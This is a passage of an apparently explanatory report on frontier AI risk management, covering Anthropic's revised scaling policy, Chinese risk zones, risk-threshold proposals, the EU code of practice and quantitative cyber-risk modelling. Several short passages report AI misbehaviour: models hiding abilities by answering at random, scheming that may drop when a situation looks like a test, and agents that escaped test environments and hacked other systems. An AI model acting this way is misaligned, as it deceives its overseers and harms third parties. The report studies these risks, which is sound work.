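Meeting the threshold does not by itself stop development. Anthropic plans to log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for security threats, test its models' behaviour more thoroughly, and publish its findings after outside review. It also recommends much stronger protections for the whole industry at this level, but says it can't commit to following them on its own.

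### Anthropic's change on pausing

Anthropic's position was stricter before February 2026. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic describes this as a commitment to reduce absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did.

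It gave up that commitment because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others carry on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both of which involve models that cross the research threshold:

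- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good.

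Neither commitment applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, or if Anthropic can't tell how good the competitor's safeguards are. Those seem the most likely situations in a race between several secretive companies.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* described the change as a decision to keep developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. This is roughly right but leaves out some restraints. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors is a major reason for going ahead. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

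In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blog post from April 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change openly. In a second post, he calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, as an April update to the policy made explicit (Anthropic, 2026). In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). This is good evidence that the new policy does not make pauses impossible, though we can infer little from it about what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its survival.

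Anthropic's argument has some force, but it would sound strange in another industry. HSE would not let a chemical works run at an intolerable risk just because the works next door was worse. HSE can refuse because it regulates both works, but no authority has comparable control over all frontier developers. Anthropic accepts that companies should not judge this themselves, and says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

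### Green, yellow and red zones in Shanghai

The closest match to HSE's three regions comes from China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. They draw two lines for each type of risk. A red line marks an intolerable level, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. The lines divide models into three zones:

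| Zone | What the developer does | Nearest region in HSE's framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Releases the model as usual and keeps monitoring it | Broadly acceptable |
| Yellow | Strengthens safeguards and controls the release | Tolerable |
| Red | Suspends development, release or both | Intolerable |

The match is imperfect because HSE's lines are yearly probabilities of death, while the Shanghai lines mostly depend on test results. The analysts consider where people will use the model and who or what might cause the harm, as well as what the model can do.

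The accompanying technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), tested recent models for seven kinds of risk and found none in the red zone. All the models were green for cyberattacks and for uncontrolled AI research. Most were green for copying themselves and for deceptive scheming, but some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's views. For biological and chemical risks, the tests could not rule out that most models were yellow.

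These results are out of date as a guide to current models, particularly for cyberattacks, but they show that a three-zone system can sort real models without accident data. Biological risk was the hard case, because the researchers could not settle on one colour and were left with a range. What happens next in such a case depends on who bears the burden of proof, as it does with Duijm's boxes on a risk matrix.

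### Rating jailbreaks

A developer that relies on safeguards also needs to know how serious a weakness in them is. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a draft scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores on ordinal scales, grouped under severity and likelihood, and combine them into one rating. They don't use incident frequencies at any stage.

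The scheme resembles MaCRA, which rates cyberattacks on ships by ease and reward. The main advantage of both is that they don't need incident data, so assessors can rate a jailbreak as soon as somebody finds it. Because the scores are only ranks, a company could reasonably use them to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but not to show that a model's residual risk is below some limit.

### Scoring the frameworks

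*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve company frameworks published by then with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria covering how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks and organise responsibility for them.

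Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices.

Companies scored especially poorly on risk tolerance, all under 25%. Stelling and colleagues wanted them to state the greatest probability and severity of harm they would accept, and to explain why their thresholds and safeguards kept the risk below that level. Many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition. The researchers argue that a company that doesn't state its tolerance still sets one implicitly by choosing its safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it or notice when it loosens.

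An AI company that adopted the best practices of all twelve companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can adopt governance practices from other industries, such as using committees and auditors, while methods for analysing frontier AI risks may still be in development.

The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may be better or worse than their practices. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. Their criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included one of them, so a company that disagreed with that proposal would score badly. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy and OpenAI has added its second framework, so some scores would now be different. The finding on tolerance probably still holds,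 because neither company has published a maximum probability.

### Capability is not risk

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and concludes that emerging AI safety practices often fit badly with established methods and may even undermine them. Capability thresholds are a clear example, because a dangerous capability is closer to a hazard, like the tank of acid, than to a risk.

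Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model to make a biological weapon. The safeguards stop 99% of them, and each of the rest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is

100 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000 a year.

If 1,000 people try and the safeguards stop only 90%, the figure is

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 1 in 10 a year.

These numbers are invented. The model has the same ability in both cases, so it falls on the same side of any capability threshold. Only the number of attempts and the quality of the safeguards differ, and together they change the risk a hundredfold.

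Developers have a good argument for using capability thresholds with weak models. A model that gives no useful help with a weapon adds practically nothing to the risk of an attack, however many people attempt one, so a company can release it without estimating that number. Meta also says that experts disagree considerably about how and when AI abilities will develop, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a threshold has been passed. On this view, a precise risk limit would suggest more knowledge than companies have, but they can measure a model's abilities before anyone is hurt.

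This defence works less well once a model crosses a threshold, because the company then has to base its argument on its safeguards, and the other factors start to matter. The defence also needs tests that can rule the ability out. In February 2026, Anthropic said of Claude Opus 4.6 that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

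A safety margin could help with that uncertainty, but the companies have struggled to set one. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold gap in scaling between the models it tested and the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to predict with confidence how big the gap should be. Its later estimate of research acceleration was 1.97 by METR's calculation, only 1.5% below the threshold of 2, so even a tiny error could have hidden that the true value was above the threshold.

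OpenAI says it includes "appropriate safety margins", such as treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule that out. It may have been applying this rule in August 2026, when *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The rule is cautious and doesn't require an estimate of how often incidents occur. But it covers only uncertainty about the model's capabilities, not error in OpenAI's estimate of how well the safeguards work.

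Marginal risk has a different problem. It is a fair measure when the baseline stays put, as when assessors compare an autonomous ship with a crewed one. If each AI company instead compares its model with the best one already available, the baseline moves with every release. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and each of five companies releases a model that raises it by 20%. Every company can truthfully say that it added only a little, but the chance has risen by a factor of

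1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5,

to about 1 in 4,000. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry's standards weaken in this way.

The simplest remedy is to use a baseline from a fixed date, as some thresholds already do. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in creating biological and chemical threats with the help available from 2021 tools. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons takes as its baseline a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. With a fixed baseline, the fifth company would have to report that the chance of catastrophe was two and a half times as high as at the baseline date, instead of a 20% increase from its own release.

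## Explicit risk limits for AI: research proposals and the EU code of practice

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to say at what point a severe risk from a model would be intolerable. They could define that point by the model's capabilities or by an estimate of the risk, and the largest developers chose capabilities. Several research groups have since argued for limits on the risk itself, and some have suggested numerical limits. The EU's code of practice asks each developer to set its own criteria and justify them.

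### What a risk threshold would state

A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as the likelihood and severity of harm that people will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a new AI system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

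The wording of a risk limit matters as much as the number. A limit that covers only the next 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes three years to build. The limit should also apply to the absolute increase in risk, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

A company could use such a limit directly by estimating the risk before a release and adding safeguards until the estimate was within the limit. Koessler and colleagues point out that British nuclear regulators and the IMO use two limits and apply the ALARP test to risks that fall between them, and that AI regulators could do the same.

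The other use is indirect, and it is the one they favour for now. Regulators or companies would use the risk threshold to decide where to put the capability thresholds. Suppose that society would accept a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Analysts expect ten groups a year to seek the model's help, and safeguards to stop 99% of them. The model may then raise the chance of success of each remaining attempt by at most

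1/10,000 ÷ (10 × 0.01) = 1 in 1,000.

Experts would choose the test result they think corresponds to an increase of 1 in 1,000, and that result would become the capability threshold. These numbers are invented, and the permitted increase depends heavily on them. With 100 groups a year, it falls to 1 in 10,000. So the indirect method still depends on the number of attempts, which nobody knows. Its advantage is that people argue about the number long before a release, when less money depends on the answer.

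### Choosing the level

Koessler and colleagues found three main ways to choose a limit. Regulators can look at the risks people already accept, as HSE did with traffic accidents. They can also copy another industry's limit or weigh costs against benefits.

Copying existing limits is the most common method, but it gives very different results for large accidents. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels sets the line for the same number of deaths at 1 in a billion per year, which is 100,000 times stricter. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes stricter as accidents get larger. It allows accidents that kill ten people at most once in 100,000 years, and accidents that kill 1,000 at most once in a billion years.

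Weighing costs against benefits is harder for AI than for shipping. Shipping analysts have used company revenue to measure benefit, but much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in the revenue of the company whose model produced it.

Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to choose the limit, since most of the people at risk are not the company's customers or shareholders. Meanwhile, they want companies to experiment with setting their own limits. A company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

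### Why the estimate should not decide alone

Koessler and colleagues nevertheless don't think a risk estimate alone should decide whether a model is released, because AI has few past incidents to count and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in infrastructure.

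A strict limit would also reward low estimates. One remedy is to divide a scenario into steps and have different assessors estimate each one. Someone who estimates only how likely a group is to acquire a pathogen can't easily steer the overall risk estimate.

So they recommend that a risk threshold inform the decision but not determine it. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

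In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks and found that none stated an acceptable level of residual risk or planned to estimate one. They want companies to quantify their uncertainty, even if the number is a guess, and to include dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The two groups disagree less about publishing numerical limits than about whether those limits should be binding. A company can easily override a limit that only informs its decision when a competitor is about to release a similar model, which is when motivated reasoning is most likely. But a binding limit would give the company a strong incentive to guess that its risk falls below the limit. Outside assessors would help with both problems, provided that the company could not pick those likely to give low estimates.

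Later work has mostly tried to make the idea easier to apply. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they might be expected to cause, each with its own safeguards. Groups at Berkeley and SaferAI have proposed specific thresholds.

### Berkeley's 25 percentage points

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) covers eight kinds of risk, from weapons to discrimination and mass unemployment. It calls for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and err on the side of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the paper treats a model as intolerable if the model raises an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack.

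To measure this, researchers can ask two groups of people to plan a fictitious attack, one using only the internet and the other using the internet and the model. Experts then estimate each plan's chance of success. If the estimates average 20% for the internet-only group and 38% for the group with the model, the increase is 18 percentage points, which is below the threshold.

If the study was small, though, the 95% confidence interval might run from 6 to 30 points. Raman and colleagues say that an interval that overlaps the threshold should lead to a larger study. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the interval's width. If the average stayed the same, the interval would then run from 12 to 24 points, and the model would pass.

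The threshold has a margin of safety because it is meant to identify a substantial increase in danger before the increase becomes severe. The researchers don't trust safeguards to replace that margin, because users can bypass them, or remove them by retraining an open model.

Whether 25 points is cautious depends on a number that the threshold leaves out. It limits the chance of success if somebody tries, but not how often anybody tries. If one group would attempt an attack every 100 years, a 25-point increase adds

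0.25 × 1/100 = 1 in 400 a year.

HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people at one site is 1 in 5,000 a year. To keep the added risk below that, attempts would have to happen less than once every 1,250 years. But a good plan on paper is much easier to produce than a working weapon, so the experts' ratings may greatly overstate the real increase. The Berkeley threshold is best understood as a capability threshold that includes a probability.

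Raman and colleagues also propose a threshold for models that deceive their testers. A model that cannot tell a test from real use should guess correctly half the time, so they provisionally set the threshold at 60%. They admit that a model capable of hiding its abilities could deliberately answer at random and score 50%.

Four months later, the same researchers wrote in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that new models were approaching the thresholds companies had set, and that society had to learn to refuse some releases. They also noted that the companies had largely defined those thresholds themselves.

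### SaferAI's paired thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a yearly risk limit and works back to two things a company can measure, how dangerous the model is and how good the protections are. If the model reaches a certain danger score, the protections must meet a certain standard, or development stops until they do.

Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and a scale for how well a company protects its model from theft. If a model solves 60% of Cybench, the company must reach security level 3 to keep the chance of at least $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The table fills in the missing steps with invented figures:

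| Cybench score | Security level | Yearly chance of theft | Chance that thieves cause the damage | Yearly risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| 60% | 3 | 5% | 15% | 0.75% |
| 80% | 3 | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% | 40% | 0.4% |

Security level 3 is enough for the weaker model but not for the stronger one. Any two of the risk limit, the score and the security level determine the third. Campos and colleagues expect companies to have few effective protections to choose from in practice, so companies will mainly be able to vary how capable they let the model become.

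This is more useful than a capability threshold alone, because it shows why a given level of security is supposed to be enough. A critic who thinks the 15% should be 50% can work out how that changes the result. But the example covers only theft. Criminals can also misuse a model through an ordinary account, so a company would need another measure for that, such as how many conversations a month get past its safeguards.

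The link between a test score and real damage is the weakest part. Campos and colleagues would ask experts which hacking task an AI model must be able to do before it raises a criminal group's chance of success by ten percentage points. They concede that such links are still difficult to make, and SaferAI has since tried to make them for cyberattacks using numerical models.

They also think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process. Another of their examples allows up to a 10% chance per year that a language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure. The figure is only meant to illustrate the format, but no regulator of chemical plants would accept a limit that high.

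### Can ALARP cover extinction?

The ALARP test needs some measure of the harm that a precaution would prevent. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that this is a problem if a model could kill or permanently disempower everyone, because even a negligible chance of such a disaster seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem by letting a developer go ahead once further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

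This doesn't work if the harm is infinite. Any reduction in the chance of an infinite loss is worth an infinite amount, so no precaution could be too expensive. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever, or never build the model.

ALARP does give an answer if the harm is finite but enormous. At the $8.7 million per death that Germany and IACS proposed for shipping, 8 billion lives are worth about $70 quadrillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth

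$70 quadrillion ÷ 1,000,000 = $70 billion.

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer might have to spend $700 billion on a precaution. If the precaution lowers the chance by only one in a billion, the figure is $700 million. No test can distinguish these two cases. Counting future generations would raise both figures enormously.

A more basic difficulty is that ALARP applies only below the upper limit, so somebody must first decide by other means what chance of extinction is intolerable. ALARP can still require a developer to take a cheap precaution that obviously helps. But regulators cannot rely on established good practice because, as Feakins and colleagues acknowledge, frontier AI does not yet have the industry standards that would define it.

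### Safety cases before and after training

Feakins and colleagues write mainly about the safety case, which British nuclear regulators formally introduced in 1965. They complain that AI researchers have adopted the name but left out much of the method.

The usual argument in an AI safety case is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engineer would also have to explain the decisions that made the design safe, since an uneventful test flight proves little by itself. In one published safety case template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it.

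For weapons risks, Feakins and colleagues would have the developer start with the training data. Because not every dangerous fact can be removed, the developer also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and adds further safeguards because the refusals are imperfect. A named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The developer records each step in a safety case, which it keeps revising until the model is retired.

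This would make it much easier for a regulator to see what a company had considered and when, but it wouldn't provide the missing probability. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, from over 10% to under 1%. If those are rates in tests, the real risk may have fallen by much less than a factor of ten, because a model might scheme less often when its situation looks like a test. A well-presented argument can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies what the company already planned to do.

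### An engineer's case for stopping

The former ExxonMobil engineer who wrote for MIRI in December 2025 argues that AI research is already far inside the intolerable region. Well-run refineries routinely accept, from a single source, at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of one death. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, but astronauts know the danger and volunteer. The median survey estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5% or 10%, and most of the people at risk have not agreed to it.

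The engineer says that an industry used to managing danger would stop immediately and keep working on the problem until its best experts agreed on a much lower estimate.

The survey figure isn't a yearly risk from one company, so the comparison needs adjusting. Suppose that the 5% is spread evenly over a century and over ten projects. Then each project's risk is

5% ÷ 100 ÷ 10 = 1 in 20,000 a year.

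A 1 in 20,000 chance per year is lower than the refinery's 1 in 10,000, but the refinery's figure is for one death. If the accident would kill 8 billion people, that chance amounts to an average of 400,000 deaths a year. It is also about 17 times the limit of three in a million that Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic bomb. The engineer's conclusion therefore holds even if the survey figure is a thousand times too high for a single project.

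The engineer's conclusion depends on the experts' median answer being roughly the right size, although the experts had no record of similar cases to learn from. If the true figure were a billion times lower, the conclusion would fail, and a survey can't rule that out. Even HSE's precautionary principle requires a good reason to expect serious harm. The engineer agrees that the case rests largely on arguments about how intelligent minds would behave, but leaves them out of the essay. A reader who finds those arguments unconvincing has little reason to accept the survey's number.

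Another reply is that the engineer has applied the limit to the wrong activity. The disaster in question comes from an AI much more capable than people, while a company deciding on a release is judging one particular model. That model could pose a small risk even if its successors would be intolerable. The engineer could answer that each release funds the next model. That is true, but then it makes more sense to limit the training of stronger models.

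Defenders of AI research also point to its benefits, such as a cure for a common cancer, which could save millions of lives. The engineer admits leaving these benefits out. Koessler and colleagues note that benefits should count in setting a limit, though companies can't later use them to excuse exceeding it. The benefits are therefore a reason to set a looser limit for AI than for a refinery, but not a reason to go without one.

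The engineer's matrix measures the risk very poorly, but it is much stronger as an argument about who has the burden of proof. In a refinery, the company must show that its risk is low, and ignorance doesn't count in its favour.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act calls large-scale dangers from the most capable models "systemic risks" and requires developers of models that pose them to assess and reduce them. It currently presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says this threshold covered every frontier model at the time. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet the requirement. Signing the code is voluntary, as the independent experts who led the drafting emphasize in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's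 *AI Act Documents*, and following it is not conclusive proof that a company has obeyed the law.

Every signatory must assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for other risks. Before putting a model on the market, it must analyse each risk and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

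The code is detailed about the procedure and leaves most of the value judgements to the developer:

| What the code requires | What the developer chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Criteria for accepting each risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | Which abilities mark each tier |
| An estimate of how likely and how severe the harm is | Words or numbers, and a score, a matrix or a probability distribution |
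| A safety margin | How large the margin is |
| Written reasons for proceeding, and the conditions under which they would stop being valid | Whether the reasons are good enough |

The safety margin must allow for abilities that improve after testing, tests that missed something, and safeguards that users get around. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes this requirement as quantifying the margin, but the code doesn't specify how big the margin should be.

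Suppose two developers each estimate that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. One accepts risks of up to 1 in 500 and uses a safety margin of two, so it releases the model. The other accepts risks of up to 1 in 1,000 and uses a safety margin of ten, so it does not. Both could be following the code if they justify their choices.

Many developers will not state a probability, because the code allows a matrix that rates an event as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares the code with five companies' frameworks, summarises the rule as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable risk. This summary overstates how strict the rule is, because capability tiers like those the companies already use can satisfy it.

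The code still places useful limits on developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, emphasises that developers must set their criteria in advance, so they can't quietly relax them just before a release. A developer may revise its framework, but must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. A near miss can require it to review the whole framework.

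The code mentions the precautionary principle for risks with too little data for a complete assessment, but concludes only that developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they look for risks. HSE may go further and regulate as if a suspected danger were real.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could do little to punish developers until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

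These powers let the Commission challenge a developer's reasons for proceeding, although it has no official risk limit to judge them against. It can more easily show that a company skipped a test or ignored its own criteria than that the criteria were too loose.

The first cases may concern testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

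Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption places such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law has a gap in its coverage of loss of control, because a model can escape before its developer has decided whether to release it.

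## Estimating AI cyber risk from benchmarks and expert judgement

The EU code lets developers describe a risk in words or in numbers. In December 2025, SaferAI published a method for producing such numbers for cyberattacks, modelled on reactor risk calculations such as WASH-1400. The method estimates how much damage attackers with AI would do in an average year, which a regulator could compare with a limit.

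### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much help a model could give.
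5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a yearly loss.

Every scenario has the same four factors:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios. These range from the diversion of a company's invoice payments by an amateur to the theft of weapons designs by a state.

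The analysts calculate an attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of its stages, each one assuming that the stage before it worked, as in a branch of a reactor event tree. If attackers can try two independent routes through a stage, only one has to work, so routes with chances of 30% and 40% give the stage a chance of 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 58%. A Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which, represents these links and connects the factors to benchmark scores.

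The experts give ranges, so the last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from those ranges. Krisper would use the same kind of simulation instead of risk matrices. Each of the 100,000 draws takes every factor from a single expert's ranges. This preserves the correlation between an expert's errors, because someone who expects AI to help attackers a great deal will probably give high answers throughout.

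### Ransomware against smaller firms

In one scenario, criminal gangs of about ten people break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, lock their computers and demand a ransom. Nobody has a list of such gangs. Murray and colleagues guessed that about 700 groups of all sizes use rented ransomware, and that 200 of them are gangs of this kind. They then assumed that 40% attack firms of this size, 40% both steal and lock data, and 29% break in by the route in question:

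200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29 ≈ 10 gangs.

Some of their sources reported data theft in 83% or more of ransomware cases. Using 83% instead of the second 40% would roughly double the estimated number of gangs.

The model assumes that a gang attempts 200 attacks a year, a figure based on three estimates. A gang of ten would have time for about 150, the record of successful attacks implied 350, and a gang that wanted one paying victim a month would need 400. The estimate of 350 assumes that about 10% of attacks succeed. Using the model's own success rate of 6.4% would raise that estimate to about 550, so an error in one factor can carry over into another.

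The 6.4% comes from nine stages that can fail, with chances of success between 50% and about 90%. For the harm, Murray and colleagues assumed that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, which comes to $165,000 per successful attack. Recovery costs another $650,000. Without AI, the yearly loss is then

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

As a check, they scaled the gangs' ransom income up to cover everyone they thought was in the business and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide for 2024. The match is reassuring about the number of paying victims, but it doesn't test the estimate of recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the harm.

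### Nine experts and five simulated ones

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on this scenario, and nine took part. The experts first worked alone. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. Skilled forecasters then led an online discussion of the experts' reasons, and the experts answered again. This form of expert elicitation is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert had 50 questions per round, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability.

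In discussion, some experts thought that AI would create few new gangs, because a newcomer's main difficulty is getting established criminals to trust them. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old, freely available ransomware. The experts also disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would be any better at negotiating a ransom.

Murray and colleagues had far too little expert time to cover all nine scenarios, so human experts estimated only the ransomware one. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five security specialists with different backgrounds. It also answered the ransomware questions so that they could compare its estimates with the human ones. Its estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. If three factors are each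 70% too low, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 1/37 of what it should be. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than Claude's, in some comparisons more than ten times as large.

The table gives the most likely value of some factors, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets. The values in the two columns with AI come from the simulated experts.

| Factor | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves nearly every benchmark task |
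| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gangs | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% | 66% (18% to 93%) | 77% (25% to 92%) |
| Recovery cost per victim | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |

With the AI of late 2025, the most likely yearly loss was $103 million, compared with a baseline of $102 million. These figures can't be compared directly, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation whose results are skewed, with a much higher average. When Murray and colleagues compared averages, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

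In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the risk appeared to fall. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way, but part of the fall came from the arithmetic. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation calculates an average from the lowest value a, the most likely value m and the highest value b:

average = (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6.

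Suppose the baseline estimate is 10 attackers, with a range from 1 to 40. The weighted average is (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) ÷ 6, or 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 10 but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the average drops to 10. The estimated risk falls by about a quarter, although the best guess has not changed.

### How uncertainty multiplies

A small invented example shows why the totals are so uncertain. Each high value is twice the best guess, and each low value is half of it:

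| Factor | Low | Best guess | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Chance of success | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $0.5m | $1m | $2m |

The best guesses multiply to $50 million a year. The four low values give about $3 million and the four high values give $800 million, a 256-fold range. All four factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme by chance. If each factor's fourfold range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total is $12.5 million to $200 million, which is 16-fold. If one mistake affects every factor, such as a general overestimate of criminals' skill, the true total could be close to one of the extremes.

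The real ranges are wider. For the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the simulated experts' 90% range ran from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, a factor of about 200. With AI that solves nearly every benchmark task, it ran from $30 million to $2.9 billion. A regulator with a limit of $500 million could not tell from either range whether the risk was tolerable. The decision would again depend on who had the burden of proof.

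Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty, so better data on any one of them would not help much. They also calculated each factor's share of the change in risk due to AI, using a logarithmic scale. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, the risk rises eightfold, and the chance of success accounts for two-thirds of the increase on this scale because quadrupling is doubling twice. The factor with the largest share varied between scenarios, but it was never the number of attacks per attacker.

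These ranges describe uncertainty about the average year, not the likelihood of an exceptionally bad one, which matters a great deal for societal risk. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses need separate modelling, and they advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

### Can two benchmarks stand for what a model can do?

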